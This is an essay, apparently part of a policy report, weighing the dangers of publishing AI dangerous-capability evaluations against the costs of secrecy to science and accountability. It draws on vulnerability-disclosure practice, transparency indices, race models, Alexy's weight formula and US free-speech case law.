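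Publishing a document's hash only hides the document if it is hard to guess. If the developer of Heron 2 published a hash of the sentence "Heron 2 scored 54%", anyone could hash that sentence with every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the document before hashing it, then reveal the number along with the document. Anthropic's documents are so detailed that guessing a whole one would be extremely difficult.

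A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real, or that Anthropic entered everything it found. The date is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the hash. An outsider who wants proof of the date needs an independently saved copy of the ledger. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, readers see only the hash and the date, so they can't tell whether the entry was a duplicate or something the company would prefer not to discuss.

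Even so, the ledger has helped outsiders hold Anthropic to its own rules. In mid-2026 the security company VulnCheck counted ten undisclosed findings that had passed the 90-day deadline and 168 more that would reach it within 30 days. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days before publication.

Developers could do the same with evaluation reports. If a company published the hash of the full report alongside the redacted one, an auditor who later read the full version could confirm that nobody had altered it. This would take almost no effort and reveal nothing hazardous, so a developer would have trouble justifying a refusal.

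### When a fix is late, slow or impossible

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about one in eight. Many of the reports were recent, and some may have been false alarms. But its models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws have not yet reached maintainers because too few people are available to handle them.

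The deadlines do not cover this backlog, because the clock starts only when a maintainer receives a report. Until then nobody is working on a fix, so the usual reason for secrecy does not apply. Sending everything at once would overwhelm volunteers with unchecked reports, so some delay is unavoidable. A second deadline, running from the day a reviewer confirms a flaw, would at least make the delay visible and give Anthropic a reason to pay for more reviewers. Projects could also share the work. *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes Akrites, which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others launched in June as a response team for critical open-source software.

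A patch protects people only once they install it. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 closed reports, and for 46 of them the team did not know when protection first reached a user's device. The delay before installation used to be a good reason to withhold technical details for a few weeks after a patch. Silvanovich argues that it no longer is, because attackers using AI can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, so waiting mainly creates a false sense of secrecy.

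She is probably right about popular software, where an attack is worth far more than the effort of studying the patch. Anthropic's 30-day wait may still protect users of obscure programs that few attackers would bother to study. The wait makes sense as a default only if Anthropic is willing to shorten it when defenders need the details, as its policy allows.

Some flaws will never get a fix. Many servers run old versions of PHP, for example, and OpenAI has asked for ideas on repairing software that no longer receives security updates. Owners of such software can protect themselves by switching off a feature, blocking certain traffic or replacing the system, but only if somebody tells them to, so full secrecy would be a poor policy. The narrowest useful measure is to withhold the working exploit while announcing the danger and the workaround. Once attackers are using a working exploit of their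 own, there is little reason to withhold the exploit either.

Hardware and critical infrastructure can justify a longer wait, because owners may need months to replace equipment. Project Zero has made rare exceptions of this kind, including for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Anthropic agrees a separate timetable with the vendor in such cases. Silvanovich otherwise rejects severity as a basis for deadlines, because it affects the harm a flaw can do and not the chance that attackers will find it. That is a fair point about suitability, but balancing has to consider both. A flaw that could shut down a power grid may deserve a longer wait than one that crashes a photo viewer, provided the grid's operators hear about it immediately.

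A hazardous output with no fix may need to be withheld in biology even if a comparable software flaw should be disclosed. A website owner who learns of an unfixable flaw can take the site offline, but the public has no similar way to protect itself from a protein design that screening misses, so publishing the sequence would mainly help attackers. The few people who could use it for defence mostly build screening tools and medical countermeasures, and a body like IBBIS can share it with them privately.

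## What does secrecy cost science and public accountability?

The harms of secrecy are easy to leave out of the balancing step because they are harder to see than the victims of a leaked exploit. When a developer withholds a transcript, for example, outside readers can't find any mistakes in it. Researchers have also measured how little developers report much better than they have measured the harm that follows.

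### Errors that outsiders cannot find

Testers' bad choices can make a result unreliable, and other people usually find those choices by repeating the test or reading its records. For example, without the notebooks from the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, readers would probably still blame the participants' clumsiness for failures that were partly due to the models' bad advice.

Outside checks of this kind seem to be rare, though the evidence is limited. Navaie read ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside red-team study of its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from 0 to 27.8%. Even if a quarter of all alignment papers cited one, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time (0.75 to the power of 10). Navaie coded the papers alone,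 as a pilot for a planned study of at least 30 papers with a second coder. The papers were not specifically about dangerous capabilities, and a lack of money or interest could explain the missing checks as well as secrecy could.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a database of AI test results of all kinds, gives a larger sample. It includes 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported. On average, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic details needed to reproduce a result, and the developers gave none. Across the database, 93.9% of results lacked the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. Disclosing the temperature wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, so danger can't explain why it is missing. These details matter because, in the few cases where several parties report the same test, their results often differ.

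### Telling a finding from an advertisement

A developer's warning that its model is dangerously good at hacking can also work as a sales pitch, because a bank that wants to test its own defences may look for the model that is best at hacking. Critics accused OpenAI of courting publicity in this way when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. If the evidence is secret, outsiders can't tell an honest warning from an exaggerated one.

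Developers also have a reason to understate danger. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, note that capability results help a company market its products, whereas risk results could expose it to lawsuits. They scored 13 developers against 100 indicators of openness, and the results fit this account fairly well:

| What the developer published | Developers out of 13 |
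|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | 12 |
| Code and prompts for reproducing its capability evaluations | 2 |
| Risk evaluations, at the model's release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for reproducing its risk evaluations | 1 (IBM) |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| How far its training data overlap with its test questions | 0 |

A dangerous-capability score indicates both how capable a model is and how much risk it poses. Outsiders cannot tell whether to adjust the score up or down, because the developer may have overstated it to market the model or understated it for fear of lawsuits.

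The marketing theory explains why a company might publish an alarming headline without the method behind it, but it doesn't explain secrecy in general, since a company that wanted to boast would publish its best scores. A developer can make its warning more believable by restricting the model to vetted users, because doing so turns away paying customers, though exclusive access can also be good marketing. Confirmation from an outside evaluator is better evidence than the warning or the restriction.

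In the index's best-known result, the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. But 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the researchers had made others stricter, so much of the drop may come from a harder test. The index also covers matters such as water use and staff organisation, which have little to do with dangerous capabilities. The average score on the risk indicators was 32%.

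Two other findings suggest that developers don't need all the secrecy they keep. When the index's researchers asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, so they had been silent about many things they were willing to reveal. In 2025, eight of the 13 developers described how they protect their models from theft. Two of the eight, Anthropic and Google, had cited security as a reason for silence on other indicators. If a company can safely describe its protections against theft in general terms, it can probably do the same for many of its evaluations.

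### Acting without knowing the danger

Governments need to know what a model could do without its safeguards and how well the safeguards hold. A test before safeguards shows what an attacker could get from a stolen or jailbroken copy. A test afterwards shows what an ordinary user could get. In a position paper, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, examined what leading developers had published and found three gaps:

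- **Missing halves.** Developers rarely reported both kinds of test. Google gave only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic gave only results from a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5. OpenAI reported both for o1.
- **Incompatible methods.** Developers used terms such as "low-refusal" and "without guardrails" without defining them. Meta's supposedly unguarded models still refused some requests.
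- **Vague results.** Meta's public account of its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 was a single sentence stating that it had found no meaningful uplift. Readers could not tell whether the tested version had safeguards.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) reports tests of four models. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone making a chemical weapon might send. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A regulator who saw only the knowledge scores would treat the two models alike. One who saw only the refusals would group o1 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 45% on knowledge, and would miss how much more a thief could gain from stealing o1.

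These models are old, and some reporting has improved. For example, SecureBio's 2026 report on GPT-5.5 gave both the state of the filters and how often the model refused. The distinction still matters for secrecy because publishing only one result can mislead people more than publishing neither.

When companies keep their findings secret, lawmakers can lose years in which they could have acted. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by California's governor, uses the oil industry as a warning. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published an optimistic booklet about fossil fuels, six months after an engineer had warned its private task force that climate change could halt world economic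 growth.

The comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies played down a danger in public, while AI developers often announce one. But AI secrecy could be worse in another way, because outsiders usually can't test an unreleased model, whereas university scientists were reaching the same conclusions about the climate as the oil companies and publishing them.

Legislators in the EU and California now rely partly on developers' safety frameworks, which set out how companies will handle severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated 12 of these frameworks in December 2025 against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. On transparency about evaluation results, Anthropic scored 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft 64% and Google DeepMind 43%, and the lowest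 score was 0%. All 12 companies scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

The ratings measure written promises, and a company may publish more or less than it promised. The zeros are still worrying, because if a developer has not promised to let evaluators publish bad news, readers can't tell whether an evaluator found nothing wrong or had to leave something out.

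Companies can also quietly weaken their promises. In February 2025 xAI committed to letting outside testers check its safeguards. By August it said in its framework only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. A company can have good reasons to change its policy, as Anthropic argued at length when it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Without such an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether a company changed its policy because it learned something or because it was backing away from its commitment.

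### Hidden rules, failures and favours

When a government keeps its testing rules secret, companies that know the rules gain an advantage over those that don't, even if no company has done anything wrong. Suppose officials will block any model that scores above 60% on a certain test, and only one of two developers knows this. That developer can add safeguards early and schedule its launch. Its rival has to guess, and may delay a harmless model or spend months on tests that nobody requires. The White House's unpublished testing framework raises this problem.

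Secrecy can also hide deliberate favouritism. The judges in *Bank Mellat* could call the Treasury's order arbitrary because they could see how the Treasury had treated comparable banks. An AI developer that fails a secret review can't see how officials treated its competitors, so it can't show that they held it to a stricter standard.

Governments have a poor record of limiting secrecy to what is dangerous. Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case against publishing the Pentagon Papers, wrote in the *Washington Post* in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication. He thought that officials who classify documents worry mainly about embarrassment. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official responsible for security, told a congressional hearing that perhaps half of classification decisions were excessive. Her figure was an estimate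 given under questioning, but she had little reason to exaggerate her own department's failings.

The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report attributed overclassification to officials' incentives. Officials risked punishment for sharing information and got few rewards for it, and nobody was held responsible for the long-term harm of classifying too much. Congress cited the commission's conclusion when it passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010.

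Staff at an AI company face some of the same incentives. An employee may lose their job for publishing a real hazard but will rarely face consequences for redacting a harmless paragraph. The company also wants people to know how capable its models are, so any excess secrecy can be expected to conceal mostly failures. The index is consistent with that prediction, since far more developers published capability results than tests of their safeguards. This doesn't prove the prediction, because some developers may have had no safeguard tests to publish.

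### Does sharing capability information speed up a race?

Some people worried about AI oppose publishing even harmless-looking results because publication might attract investment and leave less time to make AI safe. The AI researcher Paul Christiano responded to this concern in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), which he wrote at the request of the evaluation team that later became METR. He argued that sharing what models can and can't do lowers the risk of AI taking control from humans, even if it also speeds up AI progress.

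He thought the main benefit is that people are less likely to be surprised. Developers who underestimate their models spend too little on security, or wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond largely to evidence of what AI can do. He believed a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

Christiano accepted that publication could speed progress. Investors who had underestimated AI might put in more money, and researchers might use a good account of a model's weaknesses to improve it. But he expected the effect to be small, because the people building AI already know their models well and published results mostly inform everyone else. Shortages of chips and trained staff were also already limiting what more money could achieve.

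He added that some of the lost time is regained later, because faster progress now uses up easy improvements that somebody would otherwise make later. For AI agents, he guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would give back half a day later, and that a day of safety work is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful. On those figures, society breaks even, because the half day it regains is worth as much as the day it loses. The result depends heavily on how much time is regained. If none is, the whole day is lost, and if 0.9 days are, they are worth 1.8 days now, a net gain of 0.8. He made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing were 5–10 times the harm from acceleration.

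Both sides of that estimate have probably shrunk since 2023. Another benchmark score is unlikely to add much to today's investment, but it also surprises fewer people. Christiano was also writing mainly about AI takeover, not about criminals seeking help with a weapon. He wanted to share some details of how testers build agents, but those details are a form of elicitation and could help an attacker. His argument therefore supports publishing scores and descriptions of abilities more strongly than it supports publishing methods.

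Another worry is that rivals who learn how close they are will cut corners on safety to get ahead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem for states racing to develop a dangerous military technology. Each state chooses between safety and speed, and the model compares races in which nobody knows anyone's capability, each state knows only its own, or everybody knows everybody's. In the model, openness leads states to compete less if it reveals a wide gap in capability and harder if it reveals a narrow one.

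The balance depends on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the leader's chance of winning. In a standard formula from the economics of contests, a rival with capability *a* beats one with capability *b* with probability *a*ᵈ / (*a*ᵈ + *b*ᵈ), where *d* measures decisiveness. At *d* = 0, each rival has a 50% chance whatever their capabilities. With a 10% lead, the leader's chance is about 52% at *d* = 1, 72% at *d* = 10 and 99% at *d* = 50.

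In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, nobody takes risks when a lead in capability has little effect on the outcome of the race, because a little extra speed isn't worth an accident. As a lead starts to matter more, the race is at first most dangerous when each side knows only its own capability. Making everyone's capabilities public becomes the most dangerous case only when a small lead nearly settles the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too much on any single model, including theirs.

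Newer work gives another reason for openness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. In the model, hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a safe pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) similarly assumes that companies see each other's internal progress only after a delay. A company that has agreed to slow down will worry that its rival is secretly speeding up, and may speed up first.

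People disagree about how decisive a lead in the AI race is. Competitors have often matched a leading model within months, which suggests that a small lead gives little lasting advantage. That could change if a company's AI became good enough to speed up AI research, because a small lead might then grow. This would strengthen the case for keeping precise capability levels from rivals, but not from a government.

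A more practical objection is that a company required to publish every alarming result may stop looking for such results. The threat of lawsuits makes this plausible. Bommasani and colleagues reply that clear disclosure standards could reduce a company's legal exposure, since it could show it had followed good practice. That would help only if the standards also required testing, because otherwise a company could comply by running no tests and disclosing nothing.

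### What publication cannot do alone

Publishing a result doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Bommasani and colleagues, who favour more openness, accept that transparency "does not guarantee accountability or redress". They also discuss the fear of "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal but change nothing. Oil companies faced lawsuits over what they had concealed because courts could hear the claims. A worrying score on an AI test may not lead to lawsuits if no law attaches a consequence to it.

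*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should decide whom a disclosure is for and what decision it should inform. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which publishes disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it. Their example is Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models, which described a surveillance system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Such a case can help governments, security teams and other developers look for similar abuse much more than a benchmark score alone would.

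If only a small audience needs the information, the developer may not need to publish it. Bowen and colleagues want developers to give government bodies detailed methods and results when security concerns prevent publication, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that disclosure to an agency or a certified auditor is sometimes enough. How much this would offset the harm of secrecy depends on which harm is at issue.

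| Cost of secrecy | What confidential disclosure to a regulator could recover |
|---|---|
| Errors survive | Much of it, if the regulator has the staff and computing power to repeat tests |
| Warnings look like marketing | Some of it, if the regulator publicly confirms or corrects the main claim |
| Defenders are unprepared | Some of it, if the regulator passes on warnings in time |
| Lawmakers are uninformed | Some of it, through closed briefings that they cannot quote in public debate |
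| Some companies know the rules and others don't | Nothing, because the regulator already knows its own rules |
| Secrecy hides failure or favouritism | The company's failures, but not the regulator's |

Even a capable regulator cannot examine everything. Bommasani and colleagues would often prioritize publication over private disclosure because, they observe, citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is causing harm.

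## How can a small chance of catastrophe be weighed against those costs?

A redaction reaches the balancing step if it makes an attack less likely and no milder measure would protect people about as well. Someone then has to decide whether the protection is worth what readers lose. This is difficult for AI secrecy because the danger is often a very unlikely disaster, while the loss of knowledge is nearly certain but much less dramatic.

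### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to show that judges can make such comparisons rationally. He begins *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003) from much the same balancing rule as in *Oakes*, that a more harmful limit needs a more important aim, and turns it into a formula. Let *i* stand for the public's interest in knowing what AI models can do, and *j* for its interest in protection from attack:

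*W*ᵢⱼ = (*I*ᵢ × *W*ᵢ × *R*ᵢ) / (*I*ⱼ × *W*ⱼ × *R*ⱼ)

*I*ᵢ is how seriously secrecy would harm public knowledge, and *I*ⱼ is how seriously publication would harm protection from attack. *W*ᵢ and *W*ⱼ are abstract weights, the importance of each interest in general, apart from this case. *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ measure how reliable the factual assumptions on each side are. The result, *W*ᵢⱼ, is the weight of public knowledge relative to protection in this case. The developer should publish if it is above 1 and withhold if it is below 1, while exactly 1 is a tie.

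Alexy grades harms and abstract weights as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). He scores an assumption's reliability as 1 if it is certain or well supported, ½ if it is plausible, and ¼ if it is merely not evidently false.

His grades for harm come from German cases. In one, a lower court had ordered the satirical magazine *Titanic* to pay 12,000 marks to a paraplegic reserve officer it had mocked. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression. Calling the officer a "born murderer", in a series of similar jokes about public figures, harmed him only moderately or lightly, so it could not justify the award. Calling him a "cripple" harmed him seriously, and the court let the award stand for that insult.

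One developer might withhold the answers to hazardous questions in a virology test, while another might hide that its model crossed the company's own danger threshold.

| | Withholding test answers | Hiding a crossed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to public knowledge (*I*ᵢ) | 1 | 4 |
| Abstract weight of public knowledge (*W*ᵢ) | 2 | 2 |
| Reliability of the evidence for that harm (*R*ᵢ) | 1 | 1 |
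| Harm to protection if published (*I*ⱼ) | 4 | 4 |
| Abstract weight of protection (*W*ⱼ) | 4 | 4 |
| Reliability of the evidence for that harm (*R*ⱼ) | ½ | ¼ |
| Result (*W*ᵢⱼ) | 2 / 8 = ¼, so withhold | 8 / 4 = 2, so publish |

The grades are debatable, but there are reasons for them. Readers can judge a test fairly well from its score, its method and one redacted example, so they lose little without the answers, which could plausibly help somebody make a weapon. The warning that hospitals and lawmakers need most is that a threshold has been crossed. There is little evidence that announcing this would lead to an attack, though the possibility is hard to rule out.

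Harm from publication gets the highest grade in both columns, which is generous to the developer that hides the crossed threshold. The result in that developer's case is still eight times as high, because the public loses four times as much and the evidence of danger is half as reliable.

The result for the threshold is less secure than the result for the answers. Readers certainly lose the fact, but it is only plausible that hospitals or lawmakers would have acted on it. Lowering *R*ᵢ to ½ for that reason produces a tie. In German constitutional law, a tie leaves the choice largely to the legislature. A developer lacks a legislature's democratic authority, and under the Tshwane Principles' burden of proof a tie would lead to disclosure.

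The formula can also reveal an unstated judgment. When the German court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis, it described the evidence that the ban was necessary as no better than "maintainable", which is ½ on Alexy's scale. Even if the danger to public health was serious, the case for the ban came to only 4 × ½ = 2. With equal abstract weights, the court must therefore have thought that the ban interfered with liberty moderately at most. Similarly, a developer that accepts the weights in the table and hides a finding on evidence graded ¼ is implying that the public's loss is no more than moderate, which would be hard to defend if the finding is that a danger threshold has been crossed.

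Alexy's formula has no separate variable for probability, which is different from reliability. For example, we can be very sure that a lottery ticket has a tiny chance of winning. The formula's highest rating for harm is also "serious", whether an attack would kill ten people or a million. Anyone worried about catastrophe will want a method that accounts for both probability and the size of the harm.

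### Multiplying the chance by the harm

Suppose publishing a finding adds a one-in-a-million chance of an attack that would kill a million people. The expected loss is 1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000, or one death. This is an average over many decisions of the same kind, nearly all of which would cause no deaths.

Suppose also that publication would prompt hospitals to prepare for other attacks, saving 0.1 lives on average. The right choice then depends on the estimated chance of the attack.

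| Chance added by publication | Expected deaths from publishing | Choice if publishing saves 0.1 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | Publish |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | Withhold |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Withhold |

The choice changes at a chance of one in 10 million. The estimates in the table differ by a factor of 10,000, and it is hard to see what evidence could rule out most of that range. The largest laboratory trial of novices couldn't establish whether AI helped or hindered them, and measuring the effect of reading a published report would be harder.

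A little disagreement can produce such a range. Somebody might reach one in a million by multiplying three guesses of one in 100: that a person planning an attack will read the finding, that they will learn something from it they couldn't get elsewhere, and that the attack will succeed only because of what they learned. A colleague who thinks each guess is ten times too high will get one in a billion. Another who thinks each should be slightly more than twice as high will get one in 100,000. All three estimates could seem reasonable.

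Averaging the estimates does not resolve the disagreement either, because the result depends on which average is used. The ordinary average of one in a billion and one in 100,000 is about one in 200,000, or five expected deaths. The geometric average, which finds the midpoint in powers of ten, is one in 10 million, or 0.1 expected deaths. The ordinary average is the usual choice for someone who gives both estimates equal credence and wants to minimise expected deaths, but the highest estimate can largely determine it. If nine reviewers estimate one in a billion and a tenth estimates one in 1,000, the average is about one in 10,000, or 100 expected deaths. The tenth reviewer may be the only one who has understood the danger, or may have made a careless numerical error.

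The calculation is most useful when every probability in the range supports the same choice. If printing the hazardous test answers would save only 0.0001 lives, withholding them is better even at a probability of one in a billion. When the better choice depends on which probability in the range is used, a developer that cites only one has not shown that secrecy is justified. It should give the range and the guesses behind it, so that an expert can say which guess is wrong.

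### The discounted-harm test in US courts

American judges have used a verbal version of this calculation. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders for conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Chief Justice Vinson, writing for four justices, adopted a test written by appeals court judge Learned Hand. Under this test, judges ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies limiting speech as much as necessary to avoid the danger.

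Vinson then largely ignored the discount. He reasoned that even an attempted revolution that was bound to fail would do great damage, so he rejected the probability of success as the criterion. He found the danger sufficient because of the party's discipline and international tensions, but he made no real effort to estimate how likely an attempt was. If courts don't seriously discount a harm as grave as the violent overthrow of the government for its improbability, the government will almost always win.

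The court later retreated from *Dennis*. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Incitement to Imminent Lawless Action*, it reversed the convictions of lower-level party officials in *Yates v. United States* (1957) because the jury instructions had allowed a conviction for mere advocacy, however unlikely it was to lead to action. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a case about a Ku Klux Klan leader, the court ruled that a state may forbid advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. The court did not overrule *Dennis*, but a footnote reinterpreted the 1951 decision as having rested on the same principle. Justice Douglas, who had dissented in *Dennis*, wrote that the threats in such cases were "often loud but always puny".

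Hand's test survived and later helped the press. In 1975 a Nebraska judge barred reporters from publishing confessions by a man accused of murdering six people, to protect his right to a fair trial. The Supreme Court applied Hand's test in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976) and struck down the order. The justices agreed that publicity could do grave harm to a trial, but said that nobody had adequately shown that it probably would in this one. The trial judge had found only that publicity "could" affect the defendant's rights, and had not found that milder measures would fail.

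*Dennis* and *Nebraska Press* reached opposite results with the same formula, largely because the court in *Nebraska Press* required evidence of probability. *Brandenburg* is less useful for AI secrecy. It concerns people who urge others to break the law, while a weapon design can help somebody who already intends to. Its imminence requirement would also exclude most technical information, which may take months to use.

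### Do catastrophic stakes always favour secrecy?

The reasoning in *Dennis* resembles an argument that somebody could make for withholding almost anything about a dangerous AI model:

1. Publishing the finding might make a catastrophe slightly more likely.
2. A catastrophe would be so bad that even a slight increase in its probability outweighs any ordinary loss.
3. Secrecy causes only ordinary losses, such as weaker science and less public accountability.
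4. We should choose the option with the smaller expected loss.
5. Therefore, the developer should withhold the finding.

This argument is serious because a million deaths would be far worse than a year of poorly informed debate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, accepts that it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster, as governments do with terrorism.

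Premise 1 sets no lower limit on "slightly". Almost any biology textbook might make a catastrophe slightly more likely, yet few people think libraries should remove them all. Alexy's second rule helps by requiring a more certain factual basis for a more serious interference with a right. A developer that wants to hide a finding of great public importance therefore needs better evidence than the fact that nobody can disprove the danger.

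Someone worried about AI could reply that evidence of an unprecedented disaster is always thin, and that by the time it is strong, it may be too late to act. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on environmental policy, as Sunstein recounts in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against a serious or irreversible threat just because they lack full scientific certainty. That seems right, and a developer shouldn't have to prove that an attack will happen. But the declaration still requires a threat and a cost-effective response, so it doesn't support treating every conceivable danger as a sufficient reason for secrecy.

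Premise 3 is the weakest, because secrecy can also make a catastrophe more likely, by leaving governments unprepared and developers' mistakes uncorrected.

Daniel Kokotajlo describes an extreme version of this danger in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025. By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects that the first company to build AGI will keep it secret for months and use it to build more powerful systems. Perhaps a few dozen people would have to decide whether the system was trustworthy, and he thinks they would probably get it wrong. Even if they got it right, they could use the system to take power. He guesses that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the study of the company's models and safety arguments.

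Kokotajlo used to think openness would make companies race harder. He changed his mind because he came to believe they were already racing about as hard as they could, and that foreign governments would find out anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

These are forecasts, and Kokotajlo is not confident in them. Still, they need only be somewhat plausible to undermine premise 3, since premise 1 relies on possibilities that are no better established. He would let the public know what the latest systems can do and let scientists study them, but he would keep the models themselves from terrorists. His argument is a good reason to disclose that a model has crossed a threshold, but not to publish answers that would help someone make a virus.

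If publication and secrecy both add some risk of catastrophe, the size of the catastrophe may not affect which is better. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe that publication adds, *b* the chance that secrecy adds, and *N* the number of deaths. The expected deaths are then *aN* from publication and *bN* from secrecy. Suppose *a* is one in a million and *b* is three in a million. If *N* is a million, publication adds one expected death and secrecy adds three. If *N* is a billion, they add 1,000 and 3,000, and publication is still better. The choice depends on whether *a* or *b* is larger, which has to be judged from the evidence.

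This cancellation works only if the two catastrophes are about equally bad. An attack with an engineered virus might kill millions, while losing control of a very powerful AI system might kill everyone. In that case, a smaller chance of the worse disaster could outweigh a larger chance of the other, and premise 2 might support publication.

Sunstein makes a similar objection to the precautionary principle. Most decisions carry risks on all sides, so trying to avoid every risk rules out every option, including doing nothing. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* replies that the risks on the two sides are not always equivalent. If a country can avoid drilling for oil offshore by saving energy, it avoids a possible catastrophe at no appreciable risk.

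Both points apply to AI secrecy. Keeping a recipe for a pathogen secret is like saving energy, because it is hard to think of a catastrophe that printing the recipe would prevent, especially if vetted scientists can read it. Premise 3 is close to true in that case, and the argument for secrecy succeeds. But when a developer hides the fact that its model can help people make pathogens, both secrecy and disclosure carry serious risks, so high stakes alone cannot justify the secrecy.

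### Losses that nobody can reverse

Publication is harder to reverse than secrecy, which is the best reason to lean towards secrecy when the evidence is unclear. How strong a reason this is depends on what irreversibility adds to an ordinary loss. Sunstein distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse.

One way is to use option value, a concept from economics. When we expect to learn more, it can be worth giving something up to keep a choice open. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a finding is dangerous, in which case publishing it would do 100 units of harm, and that it is otherwise harmless. Publishing today has an expected loss of 1 unit. If an outside expert can settle the question within a month, and a month's delay does readers 0.2 units of harm, the developer should wait and then publish only if the finding is harmless. Ignoring the small loss from keeping a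 dangerous finding secret, the option to wait is worth 0.8 units.

The argument fails if nobody examines the finding during that month, because readers have then lost 0.2 and the developer has to make the same decision again. Option value therefore justifies a delay only if somebody is looking for the answer. The argument also fails if the delay would cause a loss of 2, perhaps because attackers are already using the capability. The developer should then publish immediately, even though it can't undo that choice.

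Lost oversight can be irreversible too. As Sunstein observes, every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time passes. Legislators who learn two years late that a model was dangerous can't prevent what happened in the meantime, even if they then amend the law. The Nebraska order would only have delayed some news reports until the court had chosen a jury, yet the Supreme Court called a prior restraint "an immediate and irreversible sanction". In Kokotajlo's scenario the loss could be permanent, since people who had used AI to take power in secret might never have to give it up.

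Most lost oversight is less permanent than that. But if a developer withholds a warning about a model's hacking ability until open-weight models catch up, hospitals and banks lose the chance to prepare, even though the developer can still publish. Irreversibility is therefore often a reason to publish a warning, although it is a reason to withhold a weapon design.

Sunstein's other idea is that some losses differ in kind, so money or another benefit can't simply make up for them. His example is the extinction of a species. A death from a preventable attack is surely such a loss. So, perhaps, is a public decision that people would have made differently if a company had told them the truth. The idea requires people to notice what kind of loss they are accepting, which is difficult once they have reduced everything to units of harm. Sunstein does not think it supports any particular policy.

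### Can anyone really balance such different things?

Some legal scholars believe that this difficulty makes balancing impossible or at least misleading. One long-standing objection is that the interests are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure, so no one can say, for example, how many lives an informed election is worth. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that, without rational standards, judges weigh interests arbitrarily or follow custom without reflecting on it.

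Alexy replies that judges don't have to compare two different things directly. They compare how important each is from a shared point of view, that of the constitution. People disagree about what a constitution requires, but they can give reasons and show one another to be wrong.

This reply works less well for a private developer, which has no constitution to interpret and may count its share price among the things that matter. However, the lack of a common measure is a limited problem, because much of the harm from secrecy is of the same kind as the harm from publication. If hiding a capability leaves hospitals open to attack, there are deaths on both sides of the balance, and these can be compared directly. Comparing deaths with the loss of public accountability remains difficult.

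In *Proportionality*, the constitutional lawyer Stavros Tsakyrakis calls proportionality a misguided quest for precision and objectivity in disputes about human rights. The legal scholar Riehm similarly complains that Alexy does not make clear how he constructs his scale.

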